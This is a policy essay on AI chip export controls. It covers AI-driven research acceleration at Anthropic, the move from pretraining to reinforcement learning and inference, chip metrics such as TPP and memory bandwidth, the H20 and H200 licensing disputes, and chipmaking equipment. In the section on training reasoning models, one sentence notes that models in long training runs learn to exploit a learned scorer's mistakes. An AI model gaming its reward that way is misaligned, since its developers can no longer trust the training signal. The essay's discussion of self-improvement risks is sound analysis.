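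The evidence for the model is also incomplete. Whitfill and colleagues checked it on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which time horizon rose fairly regularly with training compute. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it doesn't test the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments, which the researchers call contestable.

### When AI does the research

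Recursive self-improvement means using AI to help build the next generation of AI. Early examples were modest. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that found improvements that cut language models' training time by 1 percent. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors.

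The most detailed outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks studying the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

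The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent.

Training compute excludes experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this matters a great deal. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has good reason to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

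labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45,

and concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half once one counts the added R&D compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. In Tadepalli's formula, a fourfold increase in R&D compute would by itself speed up progress by 4^0.45, or about 1.9 times, which happens to be METR's figure. I wouldn't lean on the match, because You's total includes chips that serve customers and spending was already growing quickly before progress accelerated.

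Automated researchers also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes shortages of compute for experiments, inference and training among the possible bottlenecks, alongside a shortage of human labor. Whitfill and Wu write research labor as

L = H + A × K_inf / c,

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute available to run AI researchers, and c is the compute that one of them needs. As long as H dominates, a country short of chips can hire more people. Once the second term dominates, a country with a tenth of the chips has a tenth of the experiments and a tenth of the researchers. It then has a tenth of the research effort at any value of σ, and hiring no longer offers a way out.

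In that case, a follower that starts with the same algorithms and has to discover every improvement itself takes 10^λ times as long as the leader. If λ is 1, progress that takes the leader six months takes the follower five years. If researchers duplicate so much work that λ is 0.5, the same progress takes about 19 months. Leaks and published papers would shorten both times, perhaps by a lot.

### Two readings for chip policy

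Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes how this became the central dispute over the controls. It treats self-improvement as a spectrum that ends in "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help. Rhodium thinks this is not yet possible but may be near. The two camps disagree about whether reaching that point would give the leader a decisive advantage or have only gradual effects.

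Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls believe that the United States has limited time to use its compute lead, and that any delay in tightening the rules risks losing it. Amodei, who shares this view, also argues for slowing AI development. His September plan would place outside evaluators inside AI companies, have democratic governments and industry limit the pace of development together, and seek coordination with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes legislation, including speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and repeats that the United States should be "holding the line on export controls" while it negotiates. Kaplan, his colleague at Anthropic, similarly argues that while developers remain unsure how to make AI systems act as intended, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

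Amodei needs both pacing and export controls because a compute lead gives American companies little time to spare. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But if each year efficiency improves sixfold and chip stocks grow 2.5-fold, a tenfold compute lead amounts to only about ten months. American companies that delayed by a year would therefore reach those levels after a Chinese competitor that had kept to its old schedule. On this view, pacing is workable only if China slows down too, whether by agreement or for lack of chips.

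Pacing AI development would also work by limiting compute, the same input that export controls restrict. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish audited accounts of how they use their chips and move some chips from improving models to serving customers. If Barnett is right that many innovations need little compute, such limits would slow research less than the proposal's supporters hope.

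Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, and others in the technology industry see self-improvement as another step in AI's normal development. They argue that tighter controls would push China toward self-reliance sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Both sides of the debate have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the laboratories that want them.

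The case for a decisive lead depends both on compute being scarce and on whether AI systems doing research can work around a shortage of experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if experiments are a hard bottleneck (σ below 1), self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips becomes explosive only if φ is above 1, meaning that progress gets easier as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible. If σ is above 1, explosive self-improvement only requires φ + λ to be above 1. A sudden, decisive lead is therefore most plausible when the AI systems can work around the shortage, and chips then matter mainly because those systems run on them. If experiments are the hard limit, the leader keeps an advantage but doesn't pull far ahead, which is closer to the ordinary progress Huang describes.

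METR's results fit both views so far, because one company doubling its pace could be the start of an explosion or a one-time gain from better tools. Rhodium argues that both policies need the same enforcement first. Smuggling and unregulated rental of chips abroad weaken a strategy of denial. They weaken a strategy of dependence just as much, because a Chinese company that can get American chips in these ways has less reason to accept American terms.

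## What changed when compute moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference?

Until about 2023, developers improved language models mainly by pretraining bigger ones on more text. With OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, and then DeepSeek's R1, much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning and from letting the finished model write more before it answers. Both methods consist largely of generating text, which places different demands on chips than pretraining does.

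### How a reasoning model learns

DeepSeek used the simplest form of the method to train R1-Zero, its first reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 problems in every training step, or 512 answers in all. A program scored the math answers by comparing the final result with the known solution, and the programming answers by running the code against a set of tests. It also scored each answer's format. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score these answers, because models in long training runs learn to exploit such a network's mistakes.

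The training method compares each answer with the average of its group, so the model learned nothing from a problem when its 16 answers were all right or all wrong. The most useful problems are therefore those the model solves only some of the time, and a laboratory needs harder problems as its model improves.

R1-Zero's training run lasted 10,400 steps, during which the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek capped each answer at 32,768 tokens at first and doubled the cap after 8,200 steps, when both accuracy and length jumped. Longer answers were right more often, so training reinforced them without anyone instructing the model to reason at greater length.

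In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every token of text. R1-Zero got one score for each answer, which could run to tens of thousands of tokens, so reinforcement learning takes a lot of generated text for each piece of feedback. Oxford researcher Toby Ord considers the method extremely inefficient for the most advanced models (*Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, 2025).

A trained model can also do better by using more compute to answer each question. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each problem on the AIME mathematics competition 16 times and took the most common result, accuracy rose from 77.9 to 86.7 percent. This used sixteen times the compute and reduced errors by about 40 percent. Users can reserve the extra compute for hard questions, whereas a larger pretrained model uses more on every question. Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute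 can help as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although the gains often level off after a few such increases in inference compute.

### Rising capability with the same pretraining

Developers measure pretraining by its loss, the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next). A lower loss means better prediction. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and doesn't affect this loss.

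In December 2026, Kaplan compared the loss figures that OpenAI had just published with scores on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. The three Claude Sonnet models also improved, from 130 to 140, at nearly constant loss.

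o1 and o3 write far more per answer than GPT-4o, so some of the gain came from inference, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Radar Digital adds that the test settings varied between models.

DeepSeek's models allow a similar comparison, and the compute used to train them is known. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, V3 scores 133 and R1, built on the same base model, scores almost 140. Non-reasoning models had been improving by about 6 points a year, so the difference equals roughly a year of progress. DeepSeek achieved it with about 5 percent of the chip-hours used to train V3, although R1 also uses more compute to generate its longer answers. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year.

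Epoch AI had earlier dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before o1's release, and said only that it "roughly coincides" with reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, argues that the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, that could explain some of the doubling in pace that METR attributes mostly to AI doing research.

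In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), still describes methods other than pretraining as mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. Kaplan's figures are compatible with this view, because o1 and o3 needed a good base model to start from. But the figures also show that a developer can make a lot of progress without a better base model.

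Pretraining has also started to improve again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and steady improvement from GPT-5.3 onward. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a plausible explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research to much larger runs. If so, large clusters were still valuable in 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI wasn't getting much out of them.

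### Why generating text strains memory

A chip has to fetch a model's weights from memory before it can calculate with them. Arithmetic intensity is the amount of calculation it does for each byte it fetches:

arithmetic intensity = operations performed / bytes moved.

Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations and fetch about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes each second, or about 300 operations per byte fetched. Arithmetic speed limits workloads that need more operations per byte than this, and memory bandwidth (the rate at which the chip can fetch data) limits the rest.

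Suppose one H100 runs a model with 30 billion weights for a single user. Each weight occupies two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic intensity is 1 operation per byte. Fetching the 60 gigabytes of weights takes about 18 milliseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes about 0.06 milliseconds. The chip can't work on several tokens of the answer at once, because each token depends on the one before.

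In pretraining, and when a model reads a user's prompt, all the text already exists, so the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. This raises the intensity far above 300, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast the work runs.

Companies that serve many users raise the intensity by generating a token for each of them at the same time. With about 300 users, the H100 in this example would use each weight 300 times per fetch and reach its balance point. But each user also has a separate store of keys and values for the earlier text, and sharing weights doesn't reduce the time it takes to read that store. Even with DeepSeek's compression, eight conversations of 128,000 tokens each would take up 72 of an H100's 80 gigabytes. Long reasoning makes this worse because the model's reasoning tokens add to the store.

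Mixture of experts raises the number of simultaneous users needed to keep the chips' arithmetic circuits busy. DeepSeek's V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so the average expert receives one token in 32. DeepSeek would therefore need nearly 10,000 users at once, and only a large group of chips with fast links has enough memory for that many conversations.

R1-Zero's training seems to have had the same problem. If its answers averaged 8,000 tokens, generating them and training on them took about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, or 0.4 percent as many as V3's pretraining. But the run used nearly 4 percent as many chip-hours, so each chip did about a tenth as much arithmetic per hour. Slow memory would explain that, as would chips sitting idle until the longest answers were finished.

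### Fleet size and cluster size

In pretraining, chips must combine their adjustments to the weights after every step, and steps are typically seconds apart. One slow connection can hold up the whole run, so the size of the largest well-connected cluster matters a great deal. In reinforcement learning, chips can generate separate answers without exchanging data, so a lab can divide this work among several sites and send the results to a central cluster that updates the weights.

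Judging by R1-Zero's settings, the sites would need to exchange little data. DeepSeek had the model generate 8,192 answers at a time and used each batch for 16 training steps, so the chips generating answers needed new weights only about 650 times during the run. With 512 chips, the run would last about 200 hours, or about 18 minutes per batch. The weights take up roughly 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so sending them to another site in two minutes would require about 6 gigabytes a second, compared with the 400 gigabytes a second that the H800's links carry inside a server. The answers would come back as text, which takes up very little space.

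Chips that are slow at arithmetic can also do this work if they have fast memory. They lose little performance when generating text, which is why the H20 became controversial. Each site still needs enough memory to hold the whole model and good links among its own chips.

Having more chips can't fully make up for slow generation. Zhao and colleagues put the limit on DeepSeek's network at about 67 tokens a second for each user. At that speed, an answer of 65,536 tokens takes 16 minutes. Extra chips would let the laboratory collect more answers at once but wouldn't finish any single answer sooner. A laboratory with slower hardware therefore gets fewer rounds of learning in a month, however many chips it owns. It can continue training while the slowest answers are being generated, but those answers then come from an outdated version of the model. DeepSeek's formula corrects for this by comparing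 how likely the old and new versions are to produce each answer, and it limits the size of the correction.

A company that rented 2,000 chips in each of five countries would have trouble pretraining one large model on all 10,000. It could use them for reinforcement learning, and even more easily for serving customers. Small smuggled lots and rented foreign capacity are therefore worth more than when pretraining was the main use, and a rule aimed at the largest clusters misses more of the useful computing power. The controls' effectiveness now depends more on limiting the total number of chips a company can use, wherever they are.

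### Ord's argument and the case against it

Ord's central distinction is between inference at deployment, when users run a finished model, and inference during training, when a laboratory runs a model to produce material for training the next one. If the computing shifts to deployment, Ord expects chip export controls to become less effective at limiting the spread of AI. Deployment doesn't require one huge data center, so more companies can supply the computing and governments have more places to monitor.

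Thresholds based on training compute would also become less meaningful. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^27 by using 10,000 times as much inference compute. That would cost too much for everyday use but might be affordable for a few important tasks. Gains from existing methods often level off before inference compute increases that much, though Ord notes that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

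Other parts of the same argument imply that chips are more important. If a model reaches a given level by using 100 times more compute per task, the same stock of chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks. Stolen or freely published weights are also worth less, because whoever has them still has to pay for inference. The first version of Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) stated that the importance of weights would fall, and the October version added the qualifier "somewhat". A country with excellent open models and few chips would gain less from them than R1's popularity suggested.

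These claims are compatible. Inference scaling can make it harder for a government to deny a country chips and also increase how much that country loses for each chip it can't get.

Lin and Heim had argued the opposite in a RAND commentary a week before Ord's first version appeared. They said o1 and R1 made the controls more important, because performance now rose with compute during deployment as well as training. Deployment also produces material for further training, so a company that can run its models more can improve them faster. They wanted the government to restrict chips with high memory bandwidth. Their argument for the value of chips is strong, but it doesn't address Ord's point that scattered computing is harder to police.

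The later evidence on pretraining is a bigger problem for Ord's deployment scenario, which assumes that pretrained models stay near the level of GPT-5 or improve slowly. OpenAI's figures suggest that this assumption failed within months. Ord questions whether the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI admitted its test set was small.

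Inference during training could have larger effects. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by repeatedly using thousands of runs of a neural network to search for good moves, then training the network to choose those moves without the search. After 36 hours it had surpassed the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. A language model that improved this way would turn inference compute into lasting capability, and a laboratory could keep the result to itself. Ord cautions that nobody has shown the method working for language models on that scale, and that its gains might level off quickly or be limited to tasks where a program can check the answers.

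### Has the dependence on chips loosened?

For a few months, reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that R1's small run brought a large gain. But by July 2025 xAI had reportedly used as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining it, or about 10^26 operations. Ord thinks Grok 4 gained little from this. Whether or not he is right, the large early gains from small runs were gone within about six months, much as Amodei had predicted.

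Laboratories publish little about how they divide their compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving, although Anthropic proposes to report compute allocation as one of three measurements. There is no sign in their total spending that the new methods let them spend less. Compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to You's estimates.

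Usage has grown faster still. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports that the marketplace handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Agents' share rose from 19 to 79 percent, so their traffic grew about 190-fold, while all other traffic grew about 12-fold. These figures overstate the growth in computing, because agents repeatedly send the same text back to the model and companies can store and reuse much of the computation from processing it. OpenRouter may also have taken customers from other services. Even so, an increase this large makes serving models a major use of chips, and a country with one well-trained model but few chips can't meet that demand.

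The shift has thus made AI progress depend more on total computing capacity and less on having it all in one place. It has also made chip quality harder to judge from arithmetic speed. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for much of the difference, so a buyer limited to older ones falls behind faster at running agents than operations per second would suggest.

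## Which properties of a chip should the controls limit?

The export rules identify restricted chips by figures on their data sheets, such as arithmetic speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security has changed the limits several times since 2022. Nvidia responded to the first two versions by designing chips for China that stayed just inside the limits but were otherwise as fast as possible.

### Arithmetic and links in 2022

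The rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula as

TPP = 2 × M × b,

where M is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each number. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. The H100 can perform 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast, which gives the same total. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

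The 2022 rule restricted a chip if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600, so officials apparently set both limits with that chip in mind. Limiting link speed makes sense if the concern is large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange data.

But the rule did not cover a chip that was below either limit. Nvidia reduced the link speed of the A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold them to China as the A800 and H800. The H800 kept the H100's full TPP, which was more than three times the limit.

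### Performance density in 2023

When the Bureau dropped link speed from the test in October 2023, a TPP of 4,800 became enough by itself to restrict a chip. Officials also foresaw another workaround, in which a company divides one powerful chip into several smaller ones that are each below 4,800. They therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters.

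If a company divides an 800-square-millimeter chip with a TPP of 16,000 into four equal parts, each part has a TPP of only 4,000 but still has a performance density of 20. The rule restricts any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so it covers all four. The A100's density is about 6.0, which suggests officials again used the A100 as their reference.

A second tier covers weaker chips with either a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. According to Export Compliance Daily, the Bureau explained that some chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

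Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, avoided both tiers. It uses the same 814-square-millimeter piece of silicon as the H100, with much of the arithmetic capacity disabled. Its published speed is 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It would have needed a license if it had been 1.4 percent faster. The rule no longer limited link speed and had never limited memory, so Nvidia restored the H100's full link speed and added faster memory.

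| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

### How a weaker chip can generate text faster

The H20's low TPP makes it much slower than the H100 at pretraining, but text generation depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

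Suppose a model has to read 37 billion bytes per token, which is the size of DeepSeek-V3's active weights at 8 bits each. For a single user, memory sets an upper limit on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

Dividing memory bandwidth by the 37 billion bytes of weights read for each token gives 3.35 × 10^12 / (37 × 10^9), or about 91 tokens a second, for the H100. For the H20 it gives 4.0 × 10^12 / (37 × 10^9), or about 108. The H20 is 19 percent faster even though Nvidia disabled most of its arithmetic capacity, because this task uses little of it. Each token takes about 74 billion operations, which the H20 can perform in a quarter of a millisecond, while fetching the weights takes more than nine milliseconds.

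Arithmetic speed matters more when a chip serves many users at once. If a chip had to fetch only the model's weights from memory, the H20 would reach its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and 4,000 tokens a second in total. The H100 would overtake it at about 44 users and, with more users, could produce more than 26,000 tokens a second.

But each user's keys and values also use memory. Suppose they take up 2 gigabytes per user, about what the largest Llama 3.1 model needs for 4,000 tokens. Once the 37 gigabytes of weights are loaded, the H20, with 96 gigabytes of memory, has room for 29 users, and the H100, with 80 gigabytes, has room for 21. The H20 then produces up to about 1,220 tokens a second in total, and the H100 about 890. The H20 is therefore better for long conversations, and the H100 for large numbers of short ones. DeepSeek's compressed keys and values reduce the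 H20's advantage, since they take up less memory but need more arithmetic.

### The H20 and the gap in the memory rule

In December 2024 the Bureau restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately from processors. The limit applies to

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth / area of the memory package,

and is set at 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter. A memory stack that delivers 800 gigabytes a second from 110 square millimeters has a density of about 7. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the rules generally seem to allow memory built to the eight-year-old HBM2 standard and to restrict newer kinds.

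The memory controls were meant to limit chips suited to running AI models, including those that Chinese companies make themselves. But they didn't cover memory already packaged with a processor. A Chinese company couldn't import memory stacks alone, but it could import them attached to an H20. In a February 2025 RAND commentary, Lin and Heim warned that this would let China bypass the controls. They also complained that press reports had revealed the plan five months before the rule took effect, which gave Chinese companies time to stockpile.

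The Trump administration began requiring a license for the H20 that April, shortly after the House Select Committee on China reported on how the chip had helped companies such as DeepSeek. Nvidia wrote off inventory worth billions of dollars, according to Saleem, a writer for the technology site Wccftech. In July the administration reversed this policy, and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, defended the reversal.

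John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), objected in a July letter that Chinese companies also trained models on H20s. He cited reports that Tencent, a Chinese technology company, had used them to train its Hunyuan-Large model, and argued that this almost certainly took a cluster of at least 4,550 H20s, enough to meet the legal definition of a supercomputer. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, that cluster equals only about 680 H100s, a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Tencent's model shows that a company can train on H20s if it buys enough of them. The case for restricting the chip is stronger for inference, where its low TPP is much less of a handicap.

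### The H200, approved but seldom delivered

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X to China in return for a 25 percent fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case review of chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates that the MI325X has a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so this time officials set the limits just above a chip they wanted to allow.

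The seller must certify that exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. The buyer must screen anyone who rents the chips from it and keep military users out. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Exports of each product to China can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States since the product's launch.

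The limit of half prevents Nvidia from repeating its earlier strategy of making chips only for China, such as the H20. A chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero under this rule. The Bureau also requires that the chip was already for sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can use this route only for existing products.

The H200 does arithmetic 6.7 times as fast as the H20 but has only 20 percent more memory bandwidth, so the upgrade helps training much more than text generation. Officials had already accepted the H20, so allowing the H200 mostly restored the ability to train large models, which the 2023 limits were meant to deny.

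Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). The administration also argued, much as Jensen Huang has, that selling advanced chips to China would discourage Huawei and other Chinese companies from trying harder to catch up. At a January hearing, Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, called that idea a "fantasy" (BusinessWorld's *Trump's greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*) and said the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization (The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026)).

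The Commerce Department approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million chips that companies applied to send to China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent was to get 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, and both are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. If all the approved chips were H200s, they could carry out about thirty 100-day training runs at once, each using 10^26 operations. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster.

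In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was deciding case by case which chips to let in. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

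In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending October 25 but was no longer shipping them (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). She gave no reason. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Decisions in Beijing and at Nvidia thus limited the supply of H200s more than the new thresholds did. China's import restrictions also weaken the administration's argument about Huawei, because American chips can't take customers from Huawei if those customers aren't allowed to buy them.

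### Fixed or moving limits

How quickly American chips pull ahead of a fixed limit depends on which property is limited. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory bandwidth doubles about every 3.3 years. Over four years, the best American chip would get 2.3 times ahead of a fixed limit on bandwidth, compared with seven times for arithmetic speed. Nvidia's B300, from 2025, has 23.6 times the H20's TPP but only twice its memory bandwidth. A fixed TPP limit can therefore look much stricter than it is if the bottleneck moves from arithmetic to memory.

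Congress has considered limits based on particular products. The AI Overwatch Act, which Republican congressman Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would require the government to notify Congress before any chip at least as capable as the H20 is sold to adversaries (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025)). The version a House committee approved in January 2026 would also ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). A product is easier to picture than a formula, but someone still has to decide which of its properties count, because the H20 is far less capable than the H100 by one measure and more capable by another.

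The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* describes Moolenaar's proposal for a "rolling technical threshold", which would rise with Chinese technology and allow chips slightly better than the best that China can produce at scale. Chinese companies would have a reason to keep buying American chips, and a Chinese chipmaker that improved its product would soon face a slightly better import. As long as American chips improved faster than Chinese ones, the gap between the best American chip and the best one for sale in China would still widen.

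It would be hard to agree on where the limit stood. Del Sozzo and colleagues call the H200 only marginally more powerful than Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, while Moolenaar (2025) warned that sales would give China chips "generations beyond its domestic capabilities". The limit would also depend heavily on what "at scale" means, since Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025. A moving limit also has to track the right property. If Chinese chips were fast at arithmetic but had poor memory, a threshold based on TPP could allow the sale of an American chip that made up for their main weakness.

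### One property or several

Nvidia could avoid the 2022 rule by reducing only the property its customers would miss least. A rule that restricts a chip for exceeding any one of several limits is harder to evade, because the seller has to keep the chip within all of them. If the 2023 rule had kept a separate limit on link speed and added one on memory bandwidth, Nvidia couldn't have sold the H20 as designed.

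Such a rule would also be less affected by changes in how developers use chips. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, benefit from fast links between chips. The January 2026 rule requires sellers to report link speed, memory size and power use, but its numerical limits cover only TPP and memory bandwidth. Officials could use the other figures to refuse a license, if they recognized the problem in time.

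Controls that limit several properties cover more chips with ordinary uses. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the 2023 rule covered powerful gaming chips as well as data-center ones. Companies had already complained that the 2022 rule was so complex that only a few specialists could follow it, and that others would stop legitimate exports to be safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed that the rule was so complex but simplified the calculations.

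### Limits on each chip or on the total

A buyer with enough money, electricity and engineering skill can make up for much of a limit on each chip by buying more chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200. A limit on each chip works partly like a tax on computing power, and allowing the H200 cut the price per unit of TPP by about half.

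Moolenaar's plan would also have capped China's total AI compute at 10 percent of the American level. This would limit quantity directly, but it would be hard to enforce because nobody has a complete count of the chips that Chinese companies have bought, made, rented or smuggled. A limit on chip speed is easier to check, since a laboratory can test a chip's speed in an afternoon.

The government has started to limit quantity in narrower ways that don't cap China's total. The January 2026 rule ties exports of each product to its American sales, and the remote-access rule from November applies to data centers that supply "significant" compute to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

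A cap on the total could still fail if officials measured it by the wrong property. For each unit of TPP, the H20 has eight times as much memory bandwidth as the H100. Suppose the United States had only H100s and China filled a 10 percent cap on TPP entirely with H20s. China would have a tenth of the American arithmetic capacity but 80 percent of the American memory bandwidth, so it would be nearly level with the United States in generating long texts. Officials could prevent this by also capping total memory bandwidth, but they would need another cap if a different property became the bottleneck.

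## Do controls on chipmaking equipment still work if a different chip becomes important?

A limit on chips has to specify the property that matters, and that property can change. Controls on chipmaking equipment depend less on predicting it. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's AI chips and Huawei's Ascends have quite different designs, but factories make all of them with the same kinds of machines. A country without those machines would struggle to make any advanced chip, including one that nobody has designed yet. Equipment controls can therefore still work when chip designs change, but how well they work depends on what the new chip needs and how much China can make with the machines it already has.

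### The machines and who makes them

A factory builds chips in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, deposition machines add a thin film, a lithography machine uses light to print a pattern on it, and etching machines remove the material the pattern leaves exposed. Inspection machines check for defects throughout.

The wavelength of the light limits how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print:

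narrowest line = k × wavelength / NA.

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the factory's technique. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometer light and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the NA to 1.35. These "immersion" machines can print lines about 40 nanometers wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometer light and can print lines about 13 nanometers wide.

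A "7-nanometer" chip has lines 15 to 20 nanometers wide. The name stopped matching any measurement long ago. A factory without EUV can still make one by splitting each fine pattern into two to four passes on an immersion machine, as SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, does. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment.

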